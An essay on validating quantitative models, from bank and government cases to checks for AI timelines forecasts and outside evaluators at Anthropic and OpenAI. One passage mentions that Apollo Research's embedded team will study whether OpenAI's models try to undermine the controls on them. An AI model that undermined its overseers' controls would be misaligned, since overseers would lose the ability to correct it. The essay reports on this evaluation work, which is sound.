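The review fell short on incentives and influence, two of the regulators' three conditions for effective challenge. The modeller reported to a trader who wanted the new model in place. Business Insider quotes an email from the trader telling him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The reviewers lacked or didn't use the power to withdraw the model after the office ignored the conditions set for it.

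A different model showed the risk in time to act. The bank's quantitative research office calculated how much each portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, with 99% confidence. At the end of February, the investment office's figure jumped to $6.3 billion, more than four times its level seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the investment office called it "garbage". The head of the research office defended the figure, pointing to $33 billion of new derivatives, but the trading continued for another three weeks.

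The model may well have understated the risk, although Levin's letter treats the closeness of its $6.3 billion figure to the final loss as proof that it was accurate. The model gave a loss that large about a one in a hundred chance, even in a year of severe stress, and the letter itself describes the credit markets of 2012 as fairly calm. But the model correctly showed that the risk had risen sharply, which was all managers needed to know to stop buying.

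The spreadsheet error probably wasn't decisive by itself. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisories in the first four months of 2012, so one more warning might have made no difference. Levin wanted regulators to push banks towards standardised models because some banks had manipulated their own models to make risks look smaller. Standardised models would limit manipulation, but a mistake in one would affect every bank that used it.

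### The lender's model audit

In project finance, lenders decide how much to lend largely on the basis of a spreadsheet that forecasts decades of income from one project, such as a toll road or a wind farm. They usually require a specialist firm or an accountancy practice to audit the spreadsheet before they release any money. The auditor can't stop the project, but lenders can withhold the loan until they have a satisfactory report.

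Most auditors read the logic cell by cell. They use software to find each unique formula, then check that it does what its label describes and was copied correctly along the row. Some auditors also rebuild all or part of the model from the contracts and compare the results. Rebuilding is better at exposing omissions, which are hard to spot when reading someone else's formulas. A lender's audit normally compares the model with the loan agreement and the main commercial contracts, to check, for example, that it repays the debt on the agreed dates. The auditor may also check tax and accounting, and rerun the lenders' sensitivity tests.

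The auditor sends a list of queries, the developer revises the file, and they repeat this until the auditor is willing to sign. In the audits Lawrence and Lee reported, auditors queried about 150 formulas per model. If the same shares of queried formulas were real errors and large errors as in the study of 25 spreadsheets and their developers, a typical first version had about 47 errors, seven or eight of which changed a number by 10% or more.

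This is some of the better evidence that a check removes errors, because the developers then changed their files. But the calculation uses two rates from a different kind of spreadsheet. Lawrence and Lee's figures also don't show how many loans would have been refused or resized without the audit, or how many errors were left at the end.

The auditor's final report usually names the people who may rely on it and caps the auditor's liability for errors. It applies to one version of the file, so later changes need another check. Most importantly, the auditor doesn't vouch for the assumptions. If the sponsors expect 40,000 cars a day, the auditor confirms that the model handles that figure correctly, and lenders hire other advisers to judge whether the forecast is realistic.

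Those judgements can be badly wrong. Robert Bain and Lidia Polakovic of the rating agency Standard & Poor's compared forecasts with actual traffic for 104 privately financed toll roads in 2005. Traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, and on the worst road it was 14%. A shortfall of average size can ruin a project with a perfect spreadsheet. With invented numbers:

The forecast is for £120 million of tolls, which leaves £104 million after £16 million of running costs, or 1.3 times the £80 million due to lenders. With 77% of the forecast traffic, tolls would be £92.4 million, leaving £76.4 million after the same running costs, which is less than the amount due.

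The same limit applies to an audit of any model. In the earlier example, a 100-step model is unsound 30% of the time. An audit that finds 60% of its calculation errors lowers this only to 24%, because it doesn't address errors in the theory or structure.

### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run trains on the main line between London and Glasgow. Virgin went to court. While preparing their defence, officials found serious mistakes in their own work, and in October the transport secretary cancelled the competition. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

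The mistakes concerned a loan that the winner's parent company had to promise in case the franchise ran short of money. A riskier bid required a larger loan. Officials calculated its size with a model that colleagues had built for another purpose. The model gave results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash amounts that already included inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, £100 million in 2010 prices is £145 million in 2025 prices, so this kind of mistake can make a loan far too small.

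An inquiry led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw found that officials had also departed from their own published method when they set the loans, and had treated the bidders inconsistently. Nobody knows whether Virgin would have won a sound competition, but the errors were decisive because the department could no longer defend its choice in court.

The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review its other models. His *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models* (2013) counted more than 500 models critical to a department's business. He recommended that each have a named senior owner, and that the head of every department confirm each year that proper checks were in place.

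The Treasury's detailed guidance, the Aqua Book, first appeared in 2015. It assigns commissioning, doing and checking an analysis to different people, and makes a senior official responsible for the whole. The checker, called the assurer, considers both whether the analyst built the model correctly (verification) and whether it is the right model for the question (validation). The West Coast model had faults of both kinds. The amount of checking depends on the stakes, from a colleague's review of a small calculation to an outside audit of a major one.

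The assurer is often a colleague in the same department, and the official who decides whether to go ahead may be under pressure to deliver the policy. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, usually gets involved after the decision. Its *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found progress since Macpherson's review but also weaknesses in quality assurance. Departments tended to rely on a single best estimate, which hid the uncertainty, and they published too little for outsiders to challenge their models.

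These findings are about whether departments followed good practice, so they can't be used to count the wrong decisions the Aqua Book has prevented. It hasn't prevented all large errors. Ten years after it appeared, the government published the estimate of emissions from AI computing that it later raised almost a hundredfold. A journalist found the problem with a short calculation. The department either hadn't done a similar check or hadn't acted on one.

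The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has more power, since a proposal normally needs its approval to proceed. The power to block a model gives its owners a reason to correct their numbers or remove them. In response to the board's two rejections of the cloud and AI assessment, officials added a large missing cost but also replaced some numerical estimates of benefits with written descriptions.

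### Comparing independently built models

Climate scientists rely less on inspecting one another's code and more on comparing results. Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project has asked research groups to run the same experiments, such as simulating a rapid rise in carbon dioxide, and publish their results in a common format. When a model's results differ sharply from the others, its builders look for the reason. No one can forbid a group from using its model, but other scientists can give it less weight.

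In the latest completed round of the climate model comparison project, the models estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause between 1.8 and 5.6°C of warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, also used temperature records and evidence from the distant past, rather than simply averaging the models' estimates, and settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Comparing the models showed that they disagreed, but the panel needed outside evidence to decide which ones to doubt.

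Agreement between climate models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent, because research groups borrow code and ideas from one another. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011) that 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. Averaging eight independent models reduces random errors by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 4.9 for 24, and averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the models share.

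Climate modellers can also check old forecasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures. Ten matched. Some of the others were wrong because they were based on poor estimates of future emissions, and after a correction for this, 14 matched. A simple comparison of predicted and actual warming would therefore have understated how good the models' physics was.

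Models that share no code can still fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, is the standard demonstration. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two programs would rarely fail on the same input.

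Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification for a simple system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs, because some parts of the problem were harder than others for everybody.

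Voting still helped. On average a single program failed about 700 times in a million, while a group of three deciding by majority failed about 37 times, which is 19 times better. With independent failures it would have been almost 500 times better:

> A majority vote among three programs fails if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.0007² ≈ 1.5 in a million.

The programs were small and the programmers were students, so the factor of 19 won't apply elsewhere. The experiment also covered only mistakes in implementing a specification. If the specification had been wrong, all 27 programs would have shared the error, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Hatton's comparison of seismic software had the same limitation.

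### How much validation is worth

No known study measures how many decisive errors bank validators or government assurers prevent. SR 26-2 says it draws on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and it acknowledges that serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation. A bank can easily record that it reviewed every model on time, but it is much harder to know which losses the reviews prevented.

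An institution could test how well validation works by planting known errors in copies of real models and sending the copies to validators who don't know which ones are altered. Researchers have done this with spreadsheets, but no bank or government is known to have published such a test of its own validators. Comparing validated models with unvalidated ones wouldn't settle the question, because institutions check their riskiest models most carefully, so validated models could have more failures even if validation works well.

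The spreadsheet figures at least allow a rough estimate of when a check is worth the money. Suppose again that a model has a 14% chance of a decisive calculation error and that a reviewer catches 60% of such errors in time:

The review prevents a wrong decision 8.4% of the time (0.14 × 0.6). If it costs £50,000, it pays for itself when a wrong decision would cost more than about £600,000.

The same reasoning would justify spending up to about £4 million on checks for a rail franchise, where a failed competition cost £50 million, but it might not justify an outside review for a small team's budget. The estimate leaves out the delay while people wait for approval, the time developers spend on false alarms, and any benefit from catching a bad assumption, which could be the largest benefit.

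Validation can also do harm if people trust an approved model too much. Suppose managers keep a reserve of £10 million in case a model is wrong, but cut it to £5 million once the model passes an audit. If the audit has reduced the chance that the model is unsound only from 30% to 24%, as in the earlier example, they have halved their reserve when the risk has fallen by only a fifth.

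## Which checks AI forecasting uses and which it could borrow

No supervisor makes AI forecasters validate their models, so every check they use is voluntary. In late 2026 the main ones are:

| Practice | What it can catch | Who pays | Is the checker independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code and data | Calculation errors and mistyped inputs | Readers, with their time | Yes |
| Interactive tool | Results that depend on a shaky input | The modeller | Yes, but readers can change only the inputs on offer |
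| Error bounty | Any error a reader can explain | The modeller | Yes, though the modeller judges the claims |
| Invited reviewer | Errors of theory and structure | The modeller, or nobody | Partly, because the modeller picks the reviewer |
| Staff re-analysis | Fragile modelling choices and some bugs | The employer | No |
| Public correction | Nothing new, but it helps stop a known error from spreading | The modeller | No |

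### How well the voluntary checks work

Because the AI 2027 model's code was public, titotal could run the model backwards, which exposed a bug. But published code may go unread, and an earlier inspector of the same model had missed most of its problems.

Interactive tools require less effort from readers. The AI Futures Project lets visitors to its website replace the guesses in its current model with their own, which is useful because only some of the inputs are based on data. They can find out which guesses matter most, but they can't vary a factor that the modellers left out.

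Bounties are cheap. The $500 that titotal and Johnson each received would pay for only five hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. But an unclaimed bounty could mean either that the model is sound or that nobody looked, and organisers don't usually know how many hours people spent searching.

Staff know their own data better than any outsider. A METR employee's re-analysis of the time horizons after the penalty mistake covered eleven other ways of fitting the curve, one of which Gus Hamilton had already tried on METR's data. METR warns that some of these quick alternatives may contain mistakes. But staff also share their colleagues' assumptions, so they can more easily test a choice they already doubt than notice one that all their colleagues take for granted.

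Forecasters also need to hear when a source of data has stopped being reliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this problem in METR's randomised trials of how much AI speeds up programmers. Some programmers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster, so the raw results probably understated the speedup. There is no system for notifying people who use a measurement, so a takeoff modeller who had already copied the number would learn of this warning only by coming across it.

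### What METR could check at Anthropic

AI companies make forecasts and risk estimates too, often from data that outsiders can't see. In 2026 two companies let outside evaluators look at some of it.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to model validation. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey couldn't support the conclusion. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, there would have been no way to tell whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

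Five participants had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected and expected Anthropic to correct the text. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field of science. So the errors weren't decisive for METR, but only because it had evidence from outside the report.

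The next disagreement was narrower. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

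An error of 1.5% is enough to move an estimate from 1.97 to 2. Nobody can measure the speed of AI research nearly that precisely, so rechecking the arithmetic can't show whether the speedup is above 2. For its own estimate, METR had about two and a half full-time staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks (roughly 1,100 hours) and interview about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

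Outsiders can't repeat the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. That helps, but Herndon and colleagues found the faults in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper because they had the spreadsheet, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR has the equivalent for this estimate. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face makes a similar point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

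### What the evaluators at OpenAI can check

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether its AI models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) explains that Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's internal tests of model behaviour.

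None of these published plans covers OpenAI's forecasts of AI progress or its numerical estimates of risk. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, because it lists safety case documents among the material Transluce staff may read. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An evaluator could test the assumptions in one, but that isn't the purpose of the pilot.

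OpenAI also limits what the evaluators can publish:

- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee will get the full findings.
- Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

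In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Internal messages would matter to anyone validating a forecast. In the London Whale case, for example, an email showed that a trader was pressuring the people reviewing his model.

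### Are these evaluators independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's AI. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and equipment.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) considers this standard too low. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties couldn't audit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

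The criticism about authority seems right. METR is weakest on influence, one of the US bank regulators' three conditions for effective challenge. It can publish an objection but can't stop Anthropic from using a model or a risk estimate. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, though it didn't, and it has since given up that power. The criticism about social ties is harder to assess. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning twice, which is some evidence that it isn't captive, but both times it agreed that the overall risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that the risk is high.

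### Which borrowed check would have caught which error

Banks, lenders and governments use several practices that AI forecasters mostly don't. One way to judge these is to ask which of the known failures each would probably have caught:

| Failure | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Interpolation bug in AI 2027 | A backtest, or a rebuild by a second team |
| No diminishing returns in AI 2027 | None reliably |
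| Slow algorithmic progress in Davidson's model | A backtest |
| Slow algorithmic progress in Cotra's model | Scoring, after a few years |
| Penalty term in METR's curve | A rebuild |
| Chinchilla fit that stopped early | A rebuild |
| Faulty Chinchilla values in the Direct Approach | An inventory that records inputs |
| Kaplan's scaling law | None |

An inventory that ranks models by the decisions people base on them would help a research group choose which to check most, though the group would still have to find the errors itself. The inventory could also record where each input came from. Epoch AI published both the corrected Chinchilla values and the timelines model that used the faulty ones, so it could have seen from a list of inputs that the model needed rerunning.

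In a rebuild, a second team rewrites the program from its written description without seeing the original code. This works well when the code departs from what the modeller intended. The AI 2027 description was too vague to follow, so a second team would have had to ask Lifland how AI's speedup grows between now and the arrival of superhuman coders, and the answer would have exposed the bug. A rebuild can't catch an error in the description itself. Porian and colleagues, for example, began by following Kaplan's set-up and got the same wrong exponent.

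Backtests probably catch the most errors for the effort. The settings in Davidson's interactive model had software improving by about 23% a year, although he wrote in his own report that it was doubling annually. Over five years that is a factor of 2.8 against a factor of 32, so running the model over the previous five years would have exposed the problem. But AI had barely begun to speed up research before 2025, so a backtest is a weak test of the feedback that drives takeoff models. For the same reason, a backtest might have missed the lack of diminishing returns in AI 2027, which mattered mostly once AI was doing a large share of the research.

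Formal sensitivity analysis draws all the uncertain inputs from ranges at once. Cotra used single values for algorithmic progress. A later study put the halving time of the compute needed for image recognition at anywhere from 4 to 25 months. Using that range with her long-run growth in physical compute, and the 12 orders of magnitude that separated the training runs of 2020 from her target, gives:

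The target date is anywhere from 2030 to 2049 with no ceiling on algorithmic gains, but it is 2053 across the whole range with her ceiling of a 1,000-fold gain.

The method only helps if the ranges cover the structure of the model, including the ceiling, as well as its numbers.

A named person who can withhold approval makes the other checks harder to skip. The AI Futures Project could have held back the AI 2027 model until somebody had run a backtest, and a government official could have refused to publish the estimate of emissions from AI computing without a two-line comparison with the electricity grid. An approver might block a forecast because it is unwelcome. To reduce that risk, the approver should decide only whether the modellers have done the checks and reported the results.

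Scoring Cotra's forecast on a schedule would have caught her error, but only after publication. By Scott Alexander's figures, effective compute was about nine times her projection after two years. To notice the gap, someone would have needed to measure algorithmic progress, which is expensive and contested.

Forecasters already do some of this informally. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he would take it as evidence for shorter timelines if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and for longer ones if it at most doubled. This is easy to score. He also gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, which is hard to score because he didn't define the phrase there. Even with a definition, one such forecast is weak evidence about who forecasts better. If the event doesn't happen, the odds shift by only about 9% in favour of a rival who said 1% (0.99 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.09).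 It would take about 20 independent forecasts like this, with none of the events happening, to shift the odds fivefold.

No check on this list would have corrected Kaplan's law, because correcting it took more than 900 new training runs. The checks also could not settle how much compute transformative AI needs, whether time horizons will follow the faster curve, or whether Carlsmith's 40% should have been 60%.

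### AI systems as checkers

Rebuilding a model used to take a colleague several days. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, so AI systems can now do much of that work for a small timelines model. Forecasters have started to use AI for checking. For example, Thomas Kwa of METR published a calculation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, with a note that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

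The comments on that post show that such a check can leave out the inputs. Kwa argued that if every result takes researchers a fixed amount of work other than coding, faster coding can raise their output only so far. A reader had to work out that the limit depends on how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half, output can at most double, and if they spent 70%, it can rise at most 3.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.3). The algebra is right in both cases, but it can't show which share is correct.

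No known study measures how many errors AI systems miss in timelines models. The nearest evidence is Litvak's test on psychology papers, in which the best system missed 29 of 100 planted errors. The only errors that every system missed were omissions. Newer systems probably miss fewer errors.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger nuisance in a short model than in a long paper. With invented numbers:

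> A model has 100 steps, one of which is wrong. A checker catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. On average it raises 0.7 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so almost 90% of its alarms are false.

People confirmed 83% of the mistakes that GPT-5 flagged in machine learning papers, but those papers had about five mistakes each. A forecaster whose model has few errors should expect a much smaller share of the flags to be correct, and may start ignoring them. Asking an AI system to rebuild the model and compare the outputs avoids some of this problem, because someone can trace a difference between two numbers to its cause. Ideally, a different company's AI should do the rebuild, since an AI system that wrote the original code may misread the description the same way twice.

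Computer-checked proofs go further. A proof assistant such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the previous ones, which leaves essentially no room for errors in the derivation. A forecaster could use one to prove that the 5.7-year wait in the compute sketch follows from its assumptions, but the proof wouldn't show that the assumptions are true. If the true compute requirement were 100 times higher, the wait would be 8.6 years, and the proof would still be valid.

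The proof also depends on someone correctly stating what the code should do. If Lifland had specified that AI's extra speed rises from 0.1 to 7.5, the proof assistant would have rejected the faulty code. But if an AI system had inferred the rule from that code, it could have copied the error into the rule and then proved that the code followed it.

### A review for a small research group

A small group can't spend 1,100 hours on a check, and usually doesn't need to. The plan below is for a timelines model that has about 100 formulas and that people outside the group may act on. The hours in the plan are guesses, though they fit with the 3.25 hours trained auditors spent on an average spreadsheet and the 13 working days Brodeur's teams spent on a paper.

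| Step | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| List the decisions the model supports and the result that would change each one | Modeller | 2 |
| Write out every equation, unit and source | Modeller | 8 |
| Rebuild the model from that description, with AI help | Colleague who didn't build it | 8 |
| Run it from a past date and try extreme inputs | Same colleague | 4 |
| Vary the inputs and the structure together | Modeller | 4 |
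| Criticise the assumptions and look for missing factors | Paid outsider | 8 |
| Confirm that the checks happened, and approve publication | Named person | 2 |

The review takes 36 hours, plus perhaps four hours a year to compare the inputs with new data. At £60 an hour, the initial 36 hours cost £2,160. If the review prevents a wrong decision 8.4% of the time, the earlier estimate for calculation errors alone, it is worth doing when a wrong decision would cost more than about £26,000. A rough estimate in a blog post might need only the first step and a colleague to check the arithmetic. At least two outside teams should check a model that a government will use to decide the timing of a law.

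The group can also estimate how many errors remain. Suppose the colleague finds six errors and the outsider, searching separately, finds five, with three in common. The outsider found half of the colleague's six, so the outsider's five are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about ten. Together they found eight, so about two are left. This estimate will usually be too low, because some errors are hard for anybody to find.

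### Objections to reviewing forecasts

Review takes time, and AI forecasts go out of date quickly. METR began reviewing the February risk report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. By then people had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and the review didn't apply to Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A 36-hour review would delay a forecast by about a week, which seems acceptable for a model that took months to build. If a decision can't wait, the group can use the model before review with a clear warning that nobody has validated it, as American banks may do with urgent models.

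Qualified people are also scarce. METR's *Updates* lists funding commitments of about $71 million over six months and five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, but no review of an outside forecaster's timelines model. Few people know enough about AI research to judge whether a takeoff model has the right structure. Much of the other checking needs less specialised skill. A journalist found the emissions error with a short calculation, and a Reddit user showed how little AI 2027's starting point mattered. Forecasting groups could also review each other's models, although groups that share assumptions would tend to miss the same errors.

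The most serious objection to review is that it makes a model look more trustworthy than it is. A pass mark would make this worse. METR's February review uses a better format, separately rating whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, whether it had given enough information, and whether METR agreed with the claim. Readers could see that METR accepted the main conclusion but thought the argument for it was weak. A review of a timelines model could do the same and list, next to the forecast date, the inputs that nobody could check.
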